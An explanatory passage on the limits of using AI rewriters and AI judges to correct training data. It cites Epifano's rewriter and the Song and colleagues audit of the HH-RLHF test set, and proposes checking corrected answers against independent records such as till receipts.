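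A rewriter may not notice when an example omits a step that people rarely write down, since it learned mostly from what people write. Its instructions can also make missing steps harder to add. Epifano's rewriter had to keep the same format and stay within 25 per cent of the original length, which leaves limited room for missing steps in a short answer.

A machine judge may also miss the omission. When Epifano had one judge apply a strict standard to the 1,712 corrections, it rejected 0.47 per cent of them, while another judge rejected 7.9 per cent. In Song and colleagues' audit of the HH-RLHF test set, Gemini identified 191 errors, but at least one of two other models agreed on only 118 of these, and both on only 38.

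Models can agree with each other and still be wrong. Song and colleagues found that trained models usually agreed with the three judges on errors that all three judges had confirmed, but they acknowledge that the models may share assumptions from training. If an answer's authors, the rewriter and the judge all treat a step as too obvious to mention, the corrected answer will still omit it and receive a good score.

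A stronger test would compare the rewritten answers with a record that does not depend on what anyone thought to write, such as a shop's till receipts or a video of the whole errand. It would also need examples of unusual but valid behaviour, such as a customer who leaves without paying because the prescription is free. A rewriter that added payment to every answer would fix the common omission but introduce errors into these unusual cases.
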